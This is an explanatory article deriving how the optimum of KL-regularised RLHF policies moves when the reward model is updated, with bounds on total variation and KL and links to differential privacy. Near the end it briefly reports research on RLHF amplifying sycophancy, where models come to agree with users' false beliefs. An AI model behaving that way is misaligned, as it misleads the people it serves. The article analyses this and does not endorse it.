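# How KL-regularised policies respond to changes in the reward model in RLHF

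## What is a KL-regularised policy, and what does updating its reward model mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. During this last stage, a penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the trained language model is called a KL-regularised policy. Developers often retrain or adjust the reward model, and a language model trained against the new scores will behave differently from one trained against the old. The size of the difference depends on the size of the adjustment and the weight of the penalty.

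### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt $x$ is the text the model receives, and a response $y$ is the complete text it returns. The policy, $\pi(y|x)$, is the probability the model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. (The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is the whole response.)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe that most later work follows. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3, the team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on all the pairs within each ranking. In the last stage, the fine-tuned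 model generated responses to 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raised the probability of the higher-scoring responses.

For a single comparison, take an example from a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, and the annotator preferred it. To get from many such choices to a score, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

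$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and the difference between two responses' rewards is the log odds that the first is preferred to the second. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training the reward model means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. If $r$ is a weighted sum of fixed features, training is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. In practice $r$ is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

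Preference labels are noisy. For example, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The same labelling effort could therefore have produced many different reward models, which is one reason to study how changing the reward model affects the policy.

### The objective and its solution

If a policy is trained only to maximise expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over the responses that tie for the highest score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the variety of the original model is then lost, even if the reward model is perfect. If the reward model is imperfect, the highest-scoring response may also be an unusual one that the reward model scores too highly.

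The remedy is to choose a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the imitation-trained model, and charge for departures from it. For each prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

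The number $\beta > 0$ is the regularisation strength. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this kind of KL penalty is the most popular form of regularisation, and most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026.

The problem has an exact solution, provided $\pi$ may be any probability distribution at all. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

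where $Z(x)$ is there to make the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the objective. The $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is only at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives essentially this argument for a single choice among actions, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives it for language models. The remaining term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the best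 score any policy can achieve on the prompt, and it is the simplest case of a soft value in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9%. Halving $\beta$ changes these to roughly 4%, 16% and 80%. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule: $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the evidence gets.

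Readers who have met the softmax function elsewhere will recognise it here. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives each of $n$ responses the same probability $1/n$, that factor cancels and

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

which is the ordinary softmax (or Boltzmann) distribution at temperature $\beta$. The penalty in this case equals $\log n$ minus the entropy of $\pi$, so penalising KL amounts to rewarding randomness. A uniform reference thus turns the problem into what reinforcement learning researchers call maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a reduction that *Soft $Q(\lambda)$* (2026) also notes. Results about softmax policies in that literature therefore concern a special case of the RLHF optimum. For language it's a rather unhelpful special case, since a uniform distribution over strings of tokens (the word-pieces from which a model builds text) is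 almost entirely gibberish, and most of what makes $\pi^*$ readable comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

### Regularisation strength, sampling temperature and KL reached

The KL coefficient $\beta$ is different from the temperature setting that users of a language model can adjust, though people sometimes confuse them because $\beta$ sits where a temperature sits in the softmax formula. The sampling temperature $T$ does nothing in training. It acts when the finished model generates text, by raising each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising before the token is drawn. For instance, *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the inverse of the KL coefficient as an inverse temperature for training, and separately reports evaluations of the trained models at a sampling temperature of 0.6.

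Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect from lowering $\beta$. Suppose a lower temperature could sharpen the distribution over whole responses by raising $\pi^*$ to a power $\alpha > 1$. The result would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}\, e^{\alpha r/\beta}$, whereas dividing $\beta$ by $\alpha$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\alpha r/\beta}$. Sharpening amplifies differences in reference probability as well as differences in reward, so the two policies agree only when the reference is uniform.

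Actual temperature sampling doesn't even do that much, because it works token by token. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a two-token example in which the strings ab, ba and bb have weights 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, and aa has weight zero. (The weights add up to 0.9, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Squaring the weights of whole strings favours starting with a, by $0.40^2 = 0.16$ against $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. A sampling temperature of one half instead squares the total weight behind each first token, which favours b, by $0.50^2 = 0.25$ against 0.16. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the mismatch to temperature sampling renormalising at every token, while whole-response sharpening normalises only once, at the end.

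The KL divergence reached in training is an outcome of the run, and one estimates it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies a definite KL for any given $\beta$, but real training runs may not reach it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to GPT-2, found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. Some of its experiments therefore used a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% per step, so the setting in those runs is the target KL rather than $\beta$. Published comparisons can mix the two conventions. Rafailov and colleagues swept target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, and $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 5 for their own method, which trains the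 policy directly on preferences. When they tested summaries, they also varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.

The derivation above also involves two different KL divergences. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ measures how far it still is from the optimum. We can't compute the second directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The network may not even be able to represent the optimum.

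### Two changes of reward that leave the optimum alone

Adding a term $f(x)$ to the reward that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because every response's weight and $Z(x)$ are multiplied by the same factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also that Bradley–Terry preference probabilities don't change, since they depend only on reward differences. The comparisons therefore cannot determine $f(x)$, but the optimal policy does not depend on it. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model by a constant so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

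Centring the reward differently doesn't change the optimal policy, but Rafailov and colleagues note that a badly centred reward can make the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning very noisy and training unstable.

The other invariance concerns scale. Multiply the reward by a positive number $c$, and the objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = c\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

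so tripling the reward has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters. Schulman and colleagues remark that one could dispense with the temperature altogether by rescaling the rewards. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, put the same fact to practical use. They imitate a model trained at strength $\beta/\lambda$ by mixing the next-token scores of the reference model and of a single model trained at $\beta$, which is an approximation (token by token again) but saves retraining for each value. In their demonstration, low $\lambda$ lets through a plan for making a fake credit card, $\lambda = 1$ produces a warning, and at $\lambda = 10$ the text begins to fall apart.

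The effect of a reward change therefore depends on $\beta$. Under the optimal policy, raising one response's reward by 0.5 while leaving another's unchanged multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation, which gives a factor of 2.7, and 0.1 by default elsewhere, which gives a factor of 148.

Unlike the offset, the reward's scale affects the predicted comparisons, because a reward difference of 2 predicts more lopsided choices than a difference of 1. A reward model fitted to more consistent annotators will tend to have larger reward differences, so a team that keeps its old $\beta$ unintentionally weakens the regularisation. A team that trains to a target KL avoids this, at least at the optimum, because the controller would raise $\beta$ in proportion to the reward's scale.

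### Measuring the change in reward and the change in policy

Write $\delta(x,y)$ for the reward update, the new reward minus the old. There are two natural measures of its size for a given prompt. The sup norm is the largest absolute change over responses, and the span is the largest change minus the smallest:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_y |\delta(x,y)|, \qquad \mathrm{span}(\delta) = \max_y \delta(x,y) - \min_y \delta(x,y)$$

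If an update adds 10 to every response's reward, its sup norm is 10 and its span is 0. Such a shift doesn't change the optimal policy, so the span is the better measure. The span is at most twice the sup norm, and half the span is the smallest sup norm achievable by subtracting a constant from the update.

For the distance between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. It works out as half the sum of the absolute differences:

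$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi') = \max_{S}\,\big|\pi(S|x) - \pi'(S|x)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\pi(y|x)-\pi'(y|x)\big|$$

The TV distance ranges from 0 to 1. If it is 0.01 on a prompt, the frequency of any category of response to that prompt, such as refusals or lies, has changed by at most one percentage point.

KL divergence also measures the difference between the old policy and the new one. It has no upper limit, and it is highly sensitive to outputs that one policy often produces but the other gives very little probability. It also depends on the order of the two policies, which is one reason why "KL distance" is, as Lambert notes, a colloquialism.

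In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta = 1$, suppose the update adds 0.5 to the reward of B only, so the sup norm and span of $\delta$ are both 0.5. The optimal policy's probabilities for A, B and C move from 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9% to 15.0%, 40.5% and 44.5%. The total variation distance is 0.113, which equals B's gain in probability. The KL divergence is 0.027 from old to new and 0.029 from new to old.

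### How reward models change

The most obvious reason for a reward model to change is new data. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new policy. These steps can be repeated, and the policy then influences its own next reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that the choice of annotators and the wording of their instructions also shape the reward, so changing either can produce a different $\delta$ even if the prompts stay the same.

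A new random seed can be enough to change the reward model, because training starts from different random numbers and ends at a different network. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, with three seeds. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups used in training. Accuracy fell only slightly, but it is a poor guide to $\delta$ because it depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Two reward models can agree on every pair in a test set while differing greatly in their margins, or on responses that nobody compared.

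Developers also change rewards on purpose. They may add a component, such as a deduction for length or a bonus from a separate safety classifier, in which case $\delta$ is that component times its weight. They may also rescale the reward. Multiplying it by $c$ gives $\delta = (c-1)\,r$, which has a large span whenever $r$ does, even though the ranking of responses stays the same.

In all these cases, we can hold the prompts, the reference policy and $\beta$ fixed and ask how far apart two policies are when one is trained on a reward $r$ and the other on an updated reward $r + \delta$. For the exact optimum, we can answer this with a formula in which the key quantity is $\delta/\beta$. Real language models only approximate that optimum and can miss it differently on each run, so we also need experiments.

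## How far can the policy move when the reward changes by a given amount?

Take one prompt, and treat the whole response as a single choice from a finite list. Let $\pi$ be the optimal policy for the old reward $r$ and $\pi'$ the optimal policy for the updated reward $r+\delta$, with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. We can write $\pi'$ exactly in terms of $\pi$ and $\delta$, and the limits on how far it can move each follow from that formula in a few lines. (The prompt stays the same throughout, so $x$ drops out of the notation.)

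### The exact update

Put $r+\delta$ into the formula for the optimum and split the exponential:

$$\pi'(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)+\delta(y))/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{\delta(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,e^{\delta(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\delta(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]}$$

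Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of $\pi$. The new policy depends on the reference policy and the old reward only through the old policy, so two teams with the same old policy, $\delta$ and $\beta$ would get the same new policy even if their references and rewards differed.

The formula for $\pi'$ also has the same form as the formula for $\pi^*$, with the old policy $\pi$ in place of the reference and $\delta$ in place of the reward. The argument that showed $\pi^*$ to be optimal, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also gives, therefore shows that $\pi'$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[\delta]$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$. At the exact optimum, retraining from the original reference on the full new reward gives the same policy as training from the old policy on only the change in reward, with the KL penalty measured from the old policy.

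For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, divide one probability by the other. The normalising factor cancels, leaving

$$\log\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi'(y')} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\delta(y)-\delta(y')}{\beta}$$

The change in the log odds between two responses therefore depends only on the difference between their reward changes, not on how probable they were before the update or on changes in the rewards of other responses.

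Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Radioactive Feedback* to hide a watermark in a reward. In their setting, a provider scores other people's model outputs from 0 to $R$ and wants to detect later whether someone trained a model on those scores. The provider secretly favours one of two harmless alternatives, such as a style of quotation mark in code. It adds a small amount $\rho R$ to the scores of good responses that use the favoured style and subtracts the same amount from those of good responses that use the other. Unless an adjusted score hits the end of the scale, this raises the log odds of a good response in the favoured style against one in the other style by $2\rho R/\beta$. Responses whose original scores differ by more than $2\rho R$ keep their order, so the watermark can move the policy without reversing any clear judgement of quality.

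Li and colleagues treat the identity as only a qualitative guide to their training runs. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which standardises rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, so the $\beta$ in their settings does not apply to the raw scores.

### How much can one probability change?

The denominator $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\delta/\beta}]$ is a weighted average, so it lies somewhere between $e^{\min\delta/\beta}$ and $e^{\max\delta/\beta}$. Dividing $e^{\delta(y)/\beta}$ by a number in that range gives

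$$e^{-\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; e^{\,\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta}$$

If the span is a tenth of $\beta$, no response's probability can rise by more than about 10.5% of its old value, or fall by more than about 9.5%. A rare response nearly reaches the upper limit when its reward rises and almost all other rewards stay the same, because the denominator is then close to its minimum.

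A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the span only needs to cover responses that the reference policy can produce. This hardly narrows the span for a language model, because its softmax output layer gives every string a nonzero probability.

Researchers in differential privacy have known this bound for years. A randomised procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism, which uses the data to score each option and picks one with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that the KL-regularised optimum is an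 exponential mechanism multiplied by the reference policy, and that the privacy guarantee still holds with this extra factor. In their setting, $\delta$ is the change in the fitted reward when one comparison enters or leaves the training data. A person who sees one sampled response then learns little about any one annotator's choice, provided the rest of the data cover the possible responses well enough that a single comparison cannot change the reward much.

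The usual guarantee for the exponential mechanism uses the sup norm and gives a factor of $e^{2\|\delta\|_\infty/\beta}$. The span is never more than twice the sup norm, so the span bound is at least as tight, and it is tighter when the update has a constant sign. For instance, a length penalty only lowers rewards, so its span is at most its sup norm. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) gives the same factor-of-two saving in the exponent for scores that a new record can move in only one direction.

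That work also introduced a slightly stronger property than differential privacy, which it calls being range-bounded, and which we need below. Take logarithms of the update formula:

$$\log\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} = \frac{\delta(y)}{\beta} - \log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]$$

The last term is the same for every response, so all the log-ratios lie in an interval of width exactly $\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta$. The two-sided inequality above alone would allow an interval twice as wide.

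### Total variation

The log odds of any set $S$ of responses, such as all refusals, can change by at most $H = \mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta$. If $S$ has probability $p$ under the old policy and $p'$ under the new, then $p'/p$ is a weighted average of the ratios $\pi'(y)/\pi(y)$ inside $S$, and $(1-p')/(1-p)$ is a weighted average of those outside. All the log-ratios lie in an interval of width $H$, so the logs of these two averages differ by at most $H$, and that difference is the change in the log odds of $S$.

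How much can a probability change if its log odds change by $H$? It moves most when it crosses even odds symmetrically, going from $\sigma(-H/2)$ to $\sigma(H/2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between these is $\tanh(H/4)$. As $S$ could be any set,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi') \;\le\; \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{span}(\delta)}{4\beta}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{span}(\delta)}{4\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{2\beta}$$

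The second step uses $\tanh(u)\le u$ and the third uses the fact that the span is at most twice the sup norm.

*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves the $\tanh$ bound for any two probability distributions, using the same reduction to a set and its complement. There, $H$ is the Hilbert projective metric, which is the largest log-ratio between the two distributions minus the smallest. For the old and new policies, $H$ equals $\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta$ exactly, so any slack in the TV bound comes from converting $H$ to TV.

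The bound is sharp. Equality requires a reward update that takes only two values, and the responses that receive the higher value must have total probability $1/(1+e^{H/2})$ under the old policy. When the span equals $\beta$, for example, these responses have probability 37.8% before the update and 62.2% after it, a change of 0.245. No update with that span can move the policy further on a single prompt, whatever the policy, the reward or the number of responses.

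The linear versions are easier to use but become empty once the span reaches $4\beta$, since TV cannot exceed 1 anyway.

A small total variation (TV) distance between two policies is no evidence that the reward changed little. Cohen and Fausti bound the reward change in terms of TV, but their bound divides by the smallest probability that either distribution assigns to any output. For language, that probability is tiny, so the bound is very loose. The reward model's scores for rare strings can change enormously before the policy changes noticeably.

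### KL divergence

Averaging the log-ratios under the old policy, with the sign reversed, gives the KL divergence from old to new:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]}{\beta}$$

To bound this, we need to know how far the logarithm of an average exponential can exceed the average itself. Hoeffding's lemma answers that: if a random quantity $X$ always lies in an interval of width $w$, then $\log\mathbb{E}[e^X] \le \mathbb{E}[X] + w^2/8$. Here $X=\delta/\beta$ and $w=\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta$, so

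$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2}{8\beta^2}$$

The same bound holds for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)$, because the old policy is a tilt of the new one by $-\delta$, which has the same span. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* uses this argument, which relies on Hoeffding's lemma, to tighten the standard privacy analysis. Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and substituting the KL bound gives the previous TV bound of $\mathrm{span}(\delta)/4\beta$.

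The square is helpful for small updates, since halving $\delta$ cuts the bound to a quarter. For large updates it is too pessimistic, because KL can't in fact exceed $H$ (each log-ratio is at most $H$ in size). One can do better still. For a given mean, the average exponential is largest when $X$ sits only at the two ends of its interval, and choosing the worst split between the ends gives a maximum of

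$$\frac{H}{e^H-1} - 1 + \log\frac{e^H-1}{H}$$

At $H=1$ this is 0.123, while Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.125, but at $H=10$ it is 6.7, while the lemma gives 12.5. *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2025) studies the corresponding question in privacy, where the constant 1/8 is also tight only as $H$ approaches zero.

The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one also determines how much a team loses if it adopts the new reward model but keeps the old policy. Any policy falls short of the best achievable objective by $\beta$ times its KL divergence to the optimal policy, so the loss is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$, which is at most $\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2/8\beta$. With a span of 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is at most 0.05 on the scale of the reward.

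### Small updates depend on the variance

These bounds allow for the least favourable old policy, and the old policy in a given case may be nothing like it. To see what a particular policy does, apply the update gradually. Let $\pi_t$ be proportional to $\pi e^{t\delta}$, so that $t=0$ gives the old policy and $t=1/\beta$ the new one. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) works out the derivatives for a policy tilted in this way. The derivative of $\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{t\delta}]$ is the mean of $\delta$ under $\pi_t$, the second derivative is its variance, and the KL divergence from the starting policy grows at the rate $t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\delta)$. Adding up the growth gives an exact expression,

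$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) = \int_0^{1/\beta} t\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\delta)\,dt$$

If the variance hardly changes on the way, we can take it outside the integral:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\delta)}{2\beta^2}$$

The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared width, and it reaches this maximum when half the probability is at each end. Substituting this maximum into the integral gives the Hoeffding bound, $\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2/8\beta^2$. The approximation comes from the same integral but uses the variance under the current policy instead of the largest possible variance.

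The approximate KL can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose that an update changes the reward of only one response, by an amount $d$, and that the policy gives this response one time in a thousand. The variance is about $0.001\,d^2$, while the maximum for that span is $0.25\,d^2$, so the approximate KL is 250 times smaller than the bound. The objective averages the reward over the responses the policy produces, and a small update leaves those roughly the same, so a rescored response that the policy almost never gives has almost no weight in the average. The span treats a response with probability one in a trillion just like the most common one. Two reward models trained from different random seeds might give very different rewards to gibberish, which would greatly increase the span but barely change the variance.

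The approximate KL is accurate when the span of $\delta$ is small relative to $\beta$. By the probability-ratio bound, the variance at any point on the path is within a factor of $e^{\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta}$ of its starting value, so the approximate KL is off by at most the same factor. The error is at most about 11% when the span is a tenth of $\beta$, but the bound is too loose to be of much use once the span is several times $\beta$.

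Another advantage of the variance is that a developer can estimate it before retraining, by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them with both reward models, and taking the variance of the differences. Sampling won't reveal the span, which matters if some rare response has a very large $\delta$. Suppose a response has probability 1 in 10,000 and $\delta/\beta=15$, and the update changes no other rewards. A thousand samples would most likely miss this response and show a variance of zero. But the tilt multiplies its odds by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, so it makes up over 99% of the new policy's output.

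### Which behaviours move?

People usually care less about the distance between two policies than about some feature of the responses, such as their length or how often they refuse. Call the feature $f(y)$ and write $w=e^{\delta/\beta}$. The new mean of $f$ is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[fw]/\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, and subtracting the old mean leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(f,\,e^{\delta/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(f,\delta)}{\beta}$$

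The approximation replaces $e^{\delta/\beta}$ with $1+\delta/\beta$, so it again requires $\delta/\beta$ to be small. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the exact version to explain why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start from the reference policy and tilt it by the whole reward, which is the special case where the old reward is zero.

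A reward update can change a feature of the responses that it doesn't directly reward. Suppose that 20% of a policy's responses cite a source, and that these average 300 words while the rest average 200. An update adds 0.1 to the reward of every response with a citation, regardless of its length. The covariance between length and the reward change $\delta$ is $0.2\times0.8\times100\times0.1=1.6$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the approximation predicts that the average response grows by 16 words. The exact increase is 20.5 words, because the share of responses with citations rises from 20% to 40.5%.

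When $f$ is a yes-or-no feature that the policy shows with probability $p$, the first-order shift becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta \mid f=1]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta \mid f=0]\Big)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$. With a gap of 0.1 between the two averages and $\beta=0.5$, a behaviour that occurs half the time becomes 5 percentage points more frequent, while one that occurs 1% of the time gains only 0.2 points. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is barely amplified when the policy gives the same answer with high probability whatever the user believes, because $p$ is then near zero.

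The average gap in reward change may give the wrong direction when the tilt is strong, because the exact formula compares averages of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which a few extreme values can dominate. For instance, suppose 99% of the responses with some behaviour lose 0.1 and the other 1% gain 1, while responses without it keep their old reward. The average reward change for the behaviour is then $-0.089$. At $\beta=1$ the behaviour becomes less common, as the average suggests. At $\beta=0.1$ it becomes much more common, because the 1% that gain reward raise the average of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ to about 221, compared with 1 for responses without the behaviour.

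### The published constants for softmax

Much of the literature states these results as bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary softmax function, which is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. A bound that holds for all inputs to softmax also holds for the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$, whatever the reference policy. This is because $\pi^*$ is the softmax, at temperature $\beta$, of the scores $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, and updating the reward simply adds $\delta$ to those scores.

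Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, use the inverse temperature $\lambda$, which is $1/\beta$ here, and prove that softmax is $\lambda$-Lipschitz when one measures both input and output by Euclidean length. Their proof looks at the quantity

$$\lambda\left(\sum_i v_i^2\,\pi(i) - \Big(\sum_i v_i\,\pi(i)\Big)^2\right)$$

for a change of scores in the direction $v$. This is $\lambda$ times the variance of $v$ under the current policy. They then discard the squared mean and bound what remains by $\lambda\sum_i v_i^2$. That step is valid but loses a factor of two.

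Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, shows that the best Lipschitz constant for a softmax with inverse temperature $\lambda$ is $\lambda/2$ in every $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge1$. (The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, $\ell_2$ is Euclidean length and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change.) The derivative of response $i$'s probability $\pi(i)$ with respect to its own score is $\lambda\pi(i)(1-\pi(i))$, and with respect to the score of another response $j$ it is $-\lambda\pi(i)\pi(j)$. The absolute values of these derivatives sum to $2\lambda\pi(i)(1-\pi(i))$, which is at most $\lambda/2$ and equals it when $\pi(i)=1/2$. This proves the result for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and an interpolation inequality extends the bound to the norms in between.

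A policy is most sensitive when it gives some response a probability of exactly one half. With $n$ responses, scores of $\log(n-1)$ for one and 0 for the others produce such a policy at $\lambda=1$. For norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and more than two responses, no policy reaches $\lambda/2$, but a policy can get arbitrarily close by splitting nearly all its probability evenly between two responses. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, often citing Gao and Pavel. Nair also rules out a value of 1/4 that Xu and colleagues reported in 2022. As a check, Nair perturbed the scores of a two-action policy for balancing a pole on a cart, with $\lambda=4$, and measured a sensitivity of 1.9996, just under the limit of 2.

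None of these constants gives the bound we want on TV, because each uses the same norm for the reward change and the policy change. The $\ell_\infty$ result limits the change in any single response's probability to $\|\delta\|_\infty/2\beta$, but small changes across a million responses could add up to a large total. The $\ell_1$ result limits the total, but in terms of the sum of $|\delta|$ over all responses, which is enormous for strings of text. Converting from one norm to another brings in the number of responses. Gao and Pavel, for example, pick up a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ when they go from Euclidean length to the largest change.

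Bounding TV requires relating the largest change in reward to the summed change in probability. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, prove a bound of this form because their analysis of games with very many players requires it. They show that the summed change in probability is at most $\mathrm{span}(\delta)/2\beta$. TV is half that sum, so this is the same linear bound given above, $\mathrm{span}(\delta)/4\beta$, and it does not depend on the number of responses.

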